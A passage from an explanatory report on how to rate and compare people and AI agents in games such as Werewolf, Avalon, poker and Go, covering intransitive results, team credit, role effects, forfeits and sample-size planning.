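| Model and bot | 0 | +62 | −62 |
| People and model | +62 | −62 | 0 |
| Bot and people | −62 | 0 | +62 |

People, the model and the bot each rank first under one of these schedules, although how well they play does not change. Collecting more games in the same proportions does not help. Ten times as many would give the same ratings and the same wrong prediction, with confidence intervals about a third as wide.

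Equal schedules don't fully solve the problem, because the ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's Elo rating. With equal schedules, one extra copy of the bot raises the model's lead over people from 0 to 70 points. With ten copies in total, the lead is 218 points, which implies that the model beats people 78% of the time. Lists of language models often include several versions from the same company, which can have much the same effect if they play alike.

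### Ordered results that ratings still get wrong

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) reserves "intransitivity" for results where no single ordering agrees with the favorite in every pair. Such an ordering can exist even when the results don't fit the Elo curve, so a wrong prediction does not prove that there is a cycle.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) give a family of such cases in *On the Limitations of Elo*. For instance, suppose people beat both the model and the bot 55% of the time, while the model beats the bot 95% of the time. People are favored against both, so they should come first, with the model second and the bot last. But if every pair plays equally often, people win 55% of their games overall and the model wins 70%. Bradley–Terry therefore puts the model 77 points above people and predicts that it beats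 them 61% of the time.

Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)))

When consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favorite, and the two players' consistencies determine how likely that player is to win. A very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This formula can reproduce all three win rates in the example by giving people the highest strength and a very low consistency. But with this formula, a reader can no longer work out a win rate from the difference in strength alone.

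When ratings mispredict games between people and agents, an evaluator should check who is favored in each pair before concluding that the results form a cycle. If the players can be ranked so that the higher one is favored in every pair, using a second number alongside the rating may be enough to fix the predictions.

### Is it a cycle or luck?

Cycles also appear by chance. If three equally good players play each other once, with no draws, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) held round-robin tournaments among 20 language models in five board games and counted the cycles. They found an average of 93 per tournament in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and 8 in chess, and concluded that the models' play was unstable.

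However, each pair met only once per tournament. Twenty players make 1,140 trios. If all the models had been equally good and no game had been drawn, luck alone would have put about 285 of those trios in cycles. The cycles are therefore weak evidence about the models. The difference between the games may be partly due to draws, which Zhou and colleagues left out of their graphs.

The Werewolf results from Game Arena show how cycles can disappear with more data. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared each pair of their eight models by counting how often one did better than the other in the same game. They found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 games, but about two cycles per sample when they drew random samples of 1,000 of those games. These comparisons average over roles and line-ups, so they could hide a cycle that arises only when, say, particular models are the Werewolves.

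In the running example, the leads around the loop sum to 442 points. With 10 games per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 208 points, so the cycle would be barely distinguishable from luck. With 40 games per pair, the standard error falls to about 104. Playing all 90 extra games between the model and the bot would reduce it only to about 174. Weaker cycles take far more games to detect. If each favorite won 55% of the time, an evaluator would need about 260 games per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at the usual 5% significance level.

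In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) describe a test for larger pools that compares each pair's average result with the result the ratings imply. They square the differences, weight them by the number of games, add them up, and simulate how large the total would be if one scale were correct. In their simulations, this test detected cycles much better than a classical test by Kendall and Smith. Their main results concern numerical outcomes such as winning margins, though they also discuss extending the method to wins and losses. They warn that when some pairs have played far more games than others, those pairs largely determine what the test can detect. In a mixed pool, those would usually be pairs of agents.

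Singh and Davidov also show that the test cannot detect a cycle if the pairings contain no closed loop. If people have played only the model, and the model has played the bot, the ratings fit both sets of results perfectly. Any cycle would stay hidden until people played the bot. Linking people to a strong agent through a weaker one creates the same kind of chain, so the check is possible only if people also play the strong agent directly.

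### Splitting the table in two

According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to be hybrids, with both an ordered and a cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two parts as follows, if every pair has played:

1. Convert each win rate into a lead in Elo points.
2. Average each player's leads over everybody on the list, including a lead of 0 over themselves. This average is the player's rating.
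3. Subtract the difference in ratings from each actual lead. What remains is the cyclic part.

In the original example, every average is zero and the whole table is cyclic. Now suppose the model's developers train it against the bot until it wins 90% of those games, a lead of 382 points, and nothing else changes. The model's rating becomes (382 − 147 + 0)/3 = 78, people stay at 0, and the bot falls to −78. The cyclic part is 225 points in each pairing. For instance, the ratings put people 78 points behind the model, but people actually lead by 147, a difference of 225.

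The model now tops the list, and the ratings imply that it beats people 61% of the time, but its actual win rate against them is still 30%. Bradley–Terry, which fits the win rates, would give the same order but a smaller lead over people, of 47 points. A developer looking only at the ratings could easily mistake better play against one bot for better play against people.

The split shows how much of a table a rating misses, but it does not by itself predict anything new. For predictions, Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a rating r and at least two more numbers, x and y:

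P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + x_A y_B − y_A x_B)))

Here r is in units of 173.7 Elo points. The extra numbers can be read as coordinates on a map. For example, people could be at (1, 0), the model at (−0.5, 0.866) and the bot at (−0.5, −0.866), equally spaced around a circle, all with a rating of 0. For people against the model, the extra term is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, so people win 70% of the time. The model beats the bot and the bot beats people at the same rate, so the formula reproduces the cycle.

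Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version beat another in 70% of their games, the second won all its games against the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. A closer fit was almost guaranteed, however, because the method used three numbers per program, or 24 in total, to describe 28 pairings.

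A fairer test is to hide some of the results and predict them from the rest. Bertrand and colleagues did this with 20% of the entries in many tables of results between game-playing programs. Their own method, with two numbers per player, predicted the hidden entries better on average than multidimensional Elo with three. On tables of random noise, methods with more numbers per player did worse because they could fit the noise more closely.

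In a mixed pool, x and y are harder to estimate for people than for agents. A person's x and y describe how their results differ from one type of opponent to another, so that person has to play several types of opponent, several times each. Five games against one agent provide almost no information about x and y. Multidimensional Elo also uses nine numbers to describe three win rates when there are only three players, so it is simpler to report the win rates directly.

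### Rating players by the hardest opposition

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, removes the effect of duplicate players. It uses a game in which two captains each choose a player, at random if they like, and try to beat the other's choice. The method looks for a mix of players that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, it takes the most even one. Each player's score is their average lead against that mix.

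The solution gives one third each to people, the model and the bot, and all three score 0. If somebody adds copies of the bot, the copies share the bot's third and no score changes. The number of games per pair doesn't matter either, except that win rates from few games are less reliable.

The scores can be hard to interpret. After the model learns to beat the bot 90% of the time, the mix shifts to 56% people and 22% each for the model and the bot, but all three still score 0, so the scores don't reflect the model's improvement. In the ordered example, where people beat both opponents 55% of the time, the mix is entirely people, so the model and the bot tie at −35 points even though the model beats the bot 95% of the time.

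The choice of averaging can change a comparison between people and agents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to published scores for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. This version also chose the mix of games. The human baseline tied for first with the best agents, and the researchers concluded that the agents had appeared superior because the set of games happened to suit them.

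Nash averaging requires a result for every pairing, and the best mix can change abruptly when a win rate changes slightly. Also, if one agent beats everybody, the mix consists of that agent alone, and results against people no longer affect anyone's score. The scores would then exclude the games most relevant to an evaluator who wants to know how agents will do against the public.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to evaluations with more than two sides. In their version, two imaginary players each choose a language model, and a third chooses the question on which to compare them. The third player scores more when the question separates the models. Once all three have settled on strategies that none of them would gain by changing alone, a model's equilibrium rating is the amount that the first player would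 gain or lose by switching to that model. The best models therefore get about 0 and weaker ones get negative numbers. (Game Arena rates its Werewolf models in a similar way, with roles in place of questions.)

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 questions, then added many copies of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model fell sharply from first place under Elo but stayed first under the equilibrium ratings, even after 500 additions. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so the test shows that the ranking resists duplicates but doesn't show that the original ranking was right.

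Such a game can have many solutions, and Liu and colleagues compared the one they chose with others from a set of 128. Their rule for choosing a solution treats near-identical options as one. To understand why an agent scored −3, a reader would have to follow all of this, whereas a win rate against people needs no explanation. The method also needs a lot of data. Eight judgements on every question for every pair of models come to 544,000, which was feasible only because a model made them.

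### Poker among ten models

Game Arena's poker contest is a good example of real results that a single ranking describes badly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the models by average winnings, but they also counted who won each match:

| Rank | Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands (95% interval) | Results in individual pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | 47 (40 to 54) | Beat all nine opponents, winning 57–76% of matches |
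| 2 | o3 | 30 (22 to 38) | Lost only to GPT-5.2; even with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 27 (15 to 39) | Winning record in only three of nine pairings |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 (12 to 24) | Won 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 (6 to 20) | Won 40% against GPT-5.2 |
| 6 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 (0 to 12) | Lost to GPT-5 mini, which won 55% |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 (−18 to −2) | Beat GPT-5 mini |
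| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 (−19 to −11) | Lost to GPT-5 mini, which won 65% |
| 9 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 (−27 to −10) | Beat GPT-5 mini |
| 10 | GPT-5 mini | −95 (−103 to −87) | Beat both Gemini models, lost to the other seven |

Grok 4 finished third because it won by large margins in a few pairings, but it beat only one more opponent than GPT-5 mini did. GPT-5 mini lost so heavily that the other nine models averaged a profit of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without its games, they would have averaged zero.

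GPT-5 mini's two wins probably come from its playing style. It raised with 98% of its hands when it had the chance to open the betting, which is far too many against an opponent who often calls or re-raises. The two Gemini models folded to such raises more often than any other model, 44% of the time for Pro and 34% for Flash, so GPT-5 mini could keep collecting their forced bets. The 55% result against Flash could be luck, since each pairing had at most 200 matches of 100 hands, but luck is a less likely explanation for the 65% result against Pro.

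The poker results contain a cycle if either Gemini model beat any of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. This seems likely because Gemini 3 Flash made a profit overall. However, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report a test for cycles only in Werewolf. The results of each pairing are more useful than the ranking for someone choosing a poker opponent. A cautious player who folds often may have more reason to worry about GPT-5 mini than its last place suggests.

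### Do people and agents form cycles?

Results can form cycles, and they have in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than human professionals. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. But an amateur on the research team beat the new program twice, once as Black and once as White, by 36.5 and 65.5 Go points. Two games are very few, though the result is no surprise because the new program plays so badly in general. Any single ranking of the amateur, KataGo and the new program must get at least one pairing badly wrong.

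*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) sorted players into rating bands and found a pattern shaped like a spinning top, with the most room for cycles around the middle of the skill range and little among the strongest players. Wang and colleagues had similar reasons to expect strong Go players to form a clear order. Their program was an exception because its training rewarded only beating KataGo.

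Among people, cycles seem to matter less in chess than in some other games. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. For pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully ordered. StarCraft results were less clearly ordered, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. Hardly anyone will play one agent 80 times for a study, so this kind of analysis isn't feasible for most mixed pools.

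There is much less evidence on people and language models, because few studies measure all three matchups among any three players. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had each model play 20 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 bots, with 300 rounds per game, and compared the results with an existing record of human play. This is a good way to compare how people and models adapt to the same opponents, but it doesn't show who would win if people and models played each other, and those results could complete a cycle.

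The CivMini and team shooter studies do have all three sides, and neither contains a cycle. The CivMini results fit a single scale within their margins of error. The shooter results also form an order, with people first, the hand-written program second and the Gemma system third, but they fit the Elo curve poorly. People led the program by about 326 points and the program led Gemma by 18, so people should have led Gemma by 344, but they led by 185. The 159-point difference is probably real, since its standard error is about 70 if all games were independent, though the same 15 people played all the human games.

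No published study seems to have measured all three pairings among people and two different agents in a hidden-role game. A single scale is unlikely to fit these games better than it fits shooters, because conversation gives players many more ways to suit or annoy a particular opponent. Whether the misfit would take the form of cycles is unknown.

### When to print the table instead

A single rating is still the best choice when most pairs have never met, and it is good enough when the results around each loop of players add up to roughly zero. A table of results for each pairing is better when the ratings clearly mispredict a pairing that matters. For safety evaluators, that pairing will usually be agents against people.

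Checking this takes many games. In the example with the uneven schedule, the ratings imply that the model beats people 59% of the time. If that were true, the model would still win three or fewer of its 10 games against people about 6% of the time, so a 3–7 record is only weak evidence against the prediction. Twelve or fewer wins in 40 games would happen less than once in 1,000 tries if the prediction were true, so an evaluator who saw that result could safely reject it.

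A full table is impractical with many people. Fifty people and ten agents make 1,770 pairings, of which 1,225 are between two people. Instead, an evaluator can group people by experience and give each agent's win rate against each group. Three groups and ten agents need only 30 entries, each with its own number of games and margin of error. The evaluator can also report the agents' ratings against one another. For the model in the running example, the entries would be 30% against people and 70% against the bot, so readers would not conclude that the model is better than people.

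## How is credit divided when people and agents share a table?

In Werewolf and Avalon, whole teams win or lose, so a player's results depend partly on their teammates. Rahimirad and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in Avalon games among agents by filling the four Good seats with different mixes of GRAIL and a weaker agent, ReCon. A team of four ReCon agents won 20% of its games, while a team of three GRAIL agents and one ReCon agent won 65%. Judged by win rate, the ReCon agent on the mixed team looks about 350 Elo points stronger than those on the all-ReCon team, although only its teammates are different.

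### An average player beside a strong agent

Suppose Ann, Ben and an ordinary agent are equally good, and a strong agent is 400 points better than any of them. They play two against two, and a team's strength is the average of its members' ratings. (TrueSkill adds the ratings instead.)

If Ann always plays with the strong agent against Ben and the ordinary agent, her team has a 200-point lead in skill and wins 76% of its games. Suppose everyone starts at 1500 and each game moves teammates' ratings by the same amount. Ann and the strong agent both rise to about 1600, while Ben and the ordinary agent fall to about 1400. These ratings correctly predict the 76% win rate, so more games will not correct them. But they place Ann 200 points above Ben, who is just as good, and level with an agent that is far better.

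Random seating breaks up the partnership:

| Ann's team | Other team | Ann's team wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and the strong agent | Ben and the ordinary agent | 76% |
| Ann and Ben | The strong and ordinary agents | 24% |
| Ann and the ordinary agent | Ben and the strong agent | 24% |

If all three line-ups are equally common, Ann, Ben and the ordinary agent each win 41% of their games and the strong agent wins 76%. The order is now right, but the win rates alone would put the strong agent only about 260 points ahead, because each player makes up only half of a team.

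A joint fit, which estimates everyone's rating at once from the full line-ups, recovers the real gap. In the first row, the combined rating of Ann and the strong agent is 400 points above that of Ben and the ordinary agent. In the second row, the combined rating of Ann and Ben is 400 points below that of the two agents. Adding the two equations cancels Ben and the strong agent, so Ann's rating equals the ordinary agent's. The strong agent's 400-point lead then follows from the first and third rows.

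The joint fit works only if people change partners. In each Avalon game with students, the one student on the Good side had three copies of the same agent as teammates. Because the same students played with both GRAIL and o4-mini, those games can be used to compare the two agents, but not to separate a student's contribution from the agents'.

### The favoured side

Role effects enter the formula as an extra term, much like the country terms in the Diplomacy ratings:

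400 × log₁₀(odds that the village wins) = H + average villager rating − average Werewolf rating

H is the village's advantage when all the players are equally good. The formula uses averages because sums would automatically favour the larger team.

Suppose Werewolves win 70% of games between equal players, so H is −147. An agent that gets a random role is a Werewolf in a quarter of its games and wins 40% overall. If the researchers make an equally skilled person a Werewolf in half of that person's games, perhaps to collect enough data on the role, the person wins 50%. Without H in the formula, the person would be rated 70 points higher than the agent.

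H must be estimated separately for each version of the game because even its sign varies. The village had the advantage under Game Arena's final rules, but Zhang and colleagues found that Werewolves won notably more often with every model and prompt tested. They attribute this mainly to the agents' difficulty reasoning with little information. If people are better villagers than agents are, the Werewolves' advantage will shrink as people join the table, and an H estimated from agents alone will be wrong for mixed tables.

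One rating per player plus H still assumes that a player is equally good in every role. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, dropped this assumption for Mini-Mafia, a four-player game in which the killer removes one villager and the detective learns who the killer is before anyone speaks. The surviving villager has to decide which of the other two to believe. If p is the killer's chance of winning, then

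ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the killer's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If d exceeds m by 1, the detective's team wins 73% of the time when v is 1, 88% when v is 2, and 50% when v is 0. The detective is equally good in all three cases, so no fixed number of points can describe what it adds to a team. The differences between villagers were large in practice: Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 51%, about the same as guessing.

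Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models, covering 140 of the 1,000 possible line-ups. On line-ups left out of the fit, the formula's average squared error was 77% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. But killers won only 35% of all games, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, always predicting 35% would have cut the error by 68%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing which side is favoured rather than who is playing.

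### Game Arena's ratings by role

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues began with each model's win rate as Werewolf, Seer, Doctor and Villager over 31,472 games. They computed equilibrium ratings much as Liu and colleagues did, but compared the models by role instead of by question. Roles that clearly separate the models get more weight, and differences that could easily be noise get less. A model's rating is its average advantage over its rivals under these weights, so it can be split into a contribution from each role.

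Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 0.10%, and GPT-5 mini came last of eight with −6.78%. The split also showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both had negative contributions as Seer. The researchers suggest that the two models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues preferred this method to Elo because Elo mixes a model's skill with the luck of its roles and separated the top models less clearly. But both methods ranked all eight models in the same order, as one would expect with so many games. Each model filled about 31,000 seats, so its share of Werewolf roles would differ from 25% by only about 0.2 percentage points. For a person who plays 20 games, the typical difference is 10 points, so correcting for roles matters much more for people than it did for these models.

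The method has no term for teammates. It relies on varied line-ups to even out their effects, so it would not have corrected for the effect of Ann's fixed partnership on Ben. The researchers list fair credit for individuals in team games as an open problem. In a separate analysis, they estimated how a team's win rate changed when one model replaced another in the same role. Adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped every kind of team, while GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates.

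When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues judged each player by their own votes, all the models got nearly the same scores, because players tended to settle on a target during the discussion and then vote together. *Beyond Survival* (2025) adds that players may vote against their real opinion to mislead others.

### Winning because others fail

All of these methods assume that the winners won by playing well. In Secret Mafia, a six-player game in the 2025 MindGames competition, that assumption was often doubtful. The harness eliminated any player who made two invalid votes in a row, and it silently corrected invalid moves by the Doctor or Detective. About half of the 882 games in the final stage contained an error. Games that an error ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, whereas a full game takes 8 to 12.

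The top agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. Sixty-one of those games counted as forfeits by another player. One agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games and seems to have caused much of this pattern of errors and forfeits. Only seven agents qualified in the division, so the others could hardly avoid playing against it.

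A forfeit raises the reliable player's rating as well as lowering the forfeiter's. If an agent's equally good opponent forfeits 30% of their games, the agent wins 65% of them and looks 108 Elo points stronger. Its TrueSkill rating would also rise, because TrueSkill is calculated only from who won.

*MINDGAMES* concludes that rankings in Secret Mafia mostly reflected how well agents survived other players' errors. As further evidence, it cites agents that had positive TrueSkill ratings but won about as often as they lost. This is weak evidence, since newcomers start at 25 and evenly matched players should win about half their games. The error counts are much more convincing, though they can't be used to determine what the ratings would have been without the errors. Everyone else at the table is also labelled an opponent in the competition's data, so some of the errors may have come from a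 reliable agent's teammates and caused it to lose.

Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026), whose agent won the division open to models of any size, give a different explanation in *Revac*. They credit the agent's memory of who had accused or defended whom, and a module that chose a suitable tone for each message. Their own test had only 13 cases, but the competition results give them some support. The final agent won 83% of 52 games, while an earlier version without the tone module won 62% of 85. Errors were evidently not the only thing that decided games, at least in that division.

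The organisers have published a fixed schedule of 96 Secret Mafia games for future entrants to play against four of the more reliable agents. Each entrant rotates through all six seats, and only its rating changes. The results list the entrant's own errors and other players' errors next to its rating.

### People among agents

People rarely send a badly formatted vote, but they run out of time, lose their connection or give up. The MindGames competition discarded games with timeouts and kept no record of them. Doing the same with people would be risky. If a person wins half of their games and abandons half of the games they lose, deleting the abandoned games raises their win rate from 50% to 67%.

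A machine-like style can also affect the vote. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) put one agent, run by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, into each of 21 Mafia games with people. The players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one. Afterwards 59.6% identified it correctly, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. The agent's messages averaged 11 words, while people's averaged 4. The most talkative player in a round was especially likely to be voted out, so the researchers had designed the agent to speak roughly as often as the other players.

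The agent won about as often as the people did, but this is weak evidence of its skill because its teammates, who were all human, shared every win and loss. Even a rather poor player would have had a similar record over 21 games.

Software faults sometimes reveal which players are agents. In *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), people accused a player of being an agent 21 times during conversations. Odd language or a system fault, such as an agent replying to itself, prompted 13 of the accusations, and the other eight came from people who were already looking for agents. In Werewolf, a fault like that could make an agent playing a villager lose the game. In DoppelBot, the classroom game described in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), such faults are meant to count against the agents, because students win by voting out the AI players who impersonate them.

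Being labelled as an AI can hurt a player's results even when the label has nothing to do with the game. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI in mixed groups earned about 18% less per round than players presented as human. They were also part of the final agreement slightly less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in Werewolf, where it could be larger because players are already looking for someone to distrust.

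A joint fit could include a separate term for the label, like a role effect. An evaluator who wants to predict results at tables where agents are easy to recognise should count the label's penalty as part of an agent's strength. To measure how well the agent reasons or persuades, the evaluator should estimate the penalty separately, which requires some games where the players don't recognise the agent.

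Recognizing the agents can also help a team. All the agents in the Avalon games with students were Good, so a student on the Good side who worked this out would have known exactly whom to trust. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that copies of GRAIL repeated themselves and were easy for people to detect. If both sides included people and agents, recognizing an agent would not reveal its side.

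### What to record

An evaluator can divide credit later only if the record of each game includes:

- Everyone at the table, with an anonymous identifier for each person and the exact model and harness for each agent. The MindGames data omit players who were killed before they could act, so villagers appear less often than they really played.
- Each player's role and side, and whether chance or the researchers assigned it.
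- The rules, the seating, the speaking order and the names on display. In Mini-Mafia, detectives won 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last, and players called Bob won 2 points more often than players called Diana.
- Every invalid move, automatic correction, timeout and disconnection, with the turn, the player responsible and that player's side.
- How the game ended, including games that somebody abandoned.
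- All messages and votes, with their times.
- What players knew about the presence of AI, whom they suspected of being one, and when they began to suspect it. A question after the game is better than nothing, but by then the vote may have influenced the answer.

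## How many games and how many people does a comparison need?

It takes hundreds of games to tell a slightly better player from an equal one. A comparison between people and agents also needs enough people, because a long series against one person shows little about how an agent would do against other people.

### How many games?

Evaluators usually plan a study so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the players are really equal, and an 80% chance of finding a difference of a chosen size when there is one. The 80% is the study's power. If an agent plays independent games with no draws, the number it needs depends on how much better it is than its opponent:

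| Agent's true win rate | Lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 points | 783 |
| 60% | 70 points | 194 |
| 64% | 100 points | 98 |
| 76% | 200 points | 27 |

For a 60% win rate, the calculation starts from two equal players. The agent's share of n games then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the evaluator declares the agent better only if its share is at least 1.96 × 0.5/√n, or 0.98/√n, above one half. If the agent really wins 60% of the time, its share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true win rate must be 0.84 standard errors above it, which is 0.412/√n. The 10-point difference between 60% and 50% has to cover both distances:

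0.10 = 0.98/√n + 0.412/√n

This gives √n = 13.92 and n = 194. A lead half as large takes about four times as many games.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 40 chess games for each pair of models. That many games gives 80% power only for rating leads of about 160 points or more, although draws make the comparison somewhat more precise. Comparing two agents by their records against people takes more games, because both win rates are uncertain. Each agent would have to play about 390 games to distinguish a 60% win rate against people from a 50% one.

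### How many people?

Suppose 20 people each play ten games against an agent. Some are good at the game and win most of their ten, while others lose nearly all of them. Two results from the same person are therefore more alike than two results from different people. The within-person correlation measures this. It is 0 if one result doesn't help to predict the same person's next one, and 1 if each person either always wins or always loses. If everybody plays m games and the correlation is r, then

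effective sample size = total games / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 games are worth 200/2.8, or about 71 independent games. No matter how many more games the same 20 people played, the total would never be worth more than 20/0.2 = 100 independent games.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. It is about what one would see if people's skill had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points and the agent were as good as the average person. The average skill of 20 people drawn from such a population is uncertain by 200/√20, or 45 points, however long they play. Luck in the games adds to this. A single game has an error of about 390 points when the players' skills vary this much, so with N people playing m games each,

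standard error of the average ≈ √((200² + 390²/m) / N)

The same 200 games can be worth very different amounts, depending on how many people play them:

| People | Games each | Effective sample size | Error of the agent's lead over the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 31 points |
| 40 | 5 | 111 | 42 points |
| 20 | 10 | 71 | 53 points |
| 10 | 20 | 42 | 69 points |
| 4 | 50 | 19 | 104 points |

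*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey in which the median user study at leading conferences such as CHI, on human–computer interaction, had 20 participants, and three quarters of studies had 46 or fewer. Some game studies have far fewer. With the same correlation, 60 games shared equally among three people would provide only as much information as about 13 independent games.

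Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern the same text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the effective sample was about a ninth of its apparent size. Many evaluators do not make this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error that is 50% too small makes a study look four times as large as it is.

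### A separate skill for each person

An evaluator can build the differences between people into the rating model:

400 × log₁₀(odds that agent A beats person i) = R_A − S_i

Here R_A is the agent's rating and S_i is the person's. The model assumes that people's ratings follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's mean and standard deviation along with the agents' ratings. Statisticians call the S_i random effects. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes them as a way to account for the dependence between results that share a player, but warns that such models can be hard to compute.

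The model also doesn't understate leads, whereas a single pooled entry for all people does. If people's skill has a standard deviation of 200 points, an agent 200 points above the average person wins about 71% of its games against people, which would look like a lead of only 160 points with a pooled entry.

A simpler way to get realistic margins of error is to bootstrap by person instead of by game. Each resample includes all the games of each person drawn, and someone drawn twice counts twice.

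Suppose four people play ten games each and win 2, 4, 6 and 8 of them, for an overall win rate of 50%. Resampling the 40 games gives a standard error of 8 percentage points, while resampling the four people gives 11. Even 11 is a little too low, because four people are too few to show how much people vary.

When several people play at one table, the analysis should resample whole groups that played together. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's choice of words affects other agents' votes in Werewolf, and resampled whole games because the votes within a game are related. If people move between tables, they can't be divided into separate groups, so a model that estimates a skill for each person is the better choice.

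### When people never win

If people lose every game, the results give only a lower limit on the agent's lead. After n straight losses, the 95% upper limit on people's chance of winning a game, p, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 100 straight losses, people might still have a 3% chance of winning each game, so the agent's lead is at least about 600 points.

This rule assumes that games are independent. If 20 people lose ten games each, it limits people's chance of winning to 3/200, or 1.5%. But suppose one person in ten has a style that beats the agent half the time. A sample of 20 people would include nobody like that 12% of the time, and people's overall chance of winning would be 5%, over three times the limit. Applying the same rule to people instead of games shows that up to about 14% of the population could be of a kind that the study missed. An evaluator should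 report both limits, especially when a few people might be able to beat an agent that seems unbeatable.

### Many agents, and stopping early

Ten agents make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Holm's method guards against this by setting stricter limits on p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The evaluator compares the smallest of the 45 p-values with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its limit. In the Werewolf study by Li and colleagues, the strongest effect on votes had a p-value of 0.009 before correction and 0.13 after correction for 15 tests.

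The correction has to cover every comparison, not only those the evaluator wants to report, so the Python library *evalci* (2026) applies it to all pairs of models. With the correction, an agent with a 60% win rate needs about 420 games instead of 194 to pass the strictest of the 45 thresholds with 80% power. If the evaluator decides in advance to compare each agent only with people, there are ten tests, and about 330 games are enough.

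A comparison needs even fewer games and people when each person plays every agent. Suppose 20 people play ten games each to compare two agents. If ten people play one agent and ten play the other, the gap between the agents has a standard error of about 105 points, because one group may be stronger. If everybody plays five games against each agent, the differences in skill cancel and the standard error is about 55 points. This assumes that people who do well against one agent do equally well against the other. Half the people should start with each agent, so that practice and fatigue affect both agents' results equally. Miller recommends the same kind of paired comparison for models that answer the same questions.

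Evaluators can also mistake chance for a real difference if they check the results as they come in and stop once the p-value falls below 0.05. With ten evenly spaced checks, they have about a 19% chance of finding a difference between equal players. They can keep this risk at 5% by fixing the number of games beforehand, or by planning a few checks with a stricter threshold at each, such as about 0.016 for five checks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state how they chose the sample size and handled early stopping.

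People may stop early too, and for reasons connected with the results. *DeepStack* (2017) reports a match between the poker program DeepStack and 33 professionals, who were each supposed to play 3,000 hands in four weeks, but only 11 finished. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100 hands overall but 39 from those who finished. By a rough calculation, it won about 74 from the 22 who dropped out, almost as much as if they had folded every hand (75). Perhaps the weaker players gave up, or those who were losing stopped trying. Leaving out the 22 would understate the program's lead over the professionals who signed up.

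### Taking the luck out of poker

Luck is a bigger problem in poker than in chess. In 2015, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. That is a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

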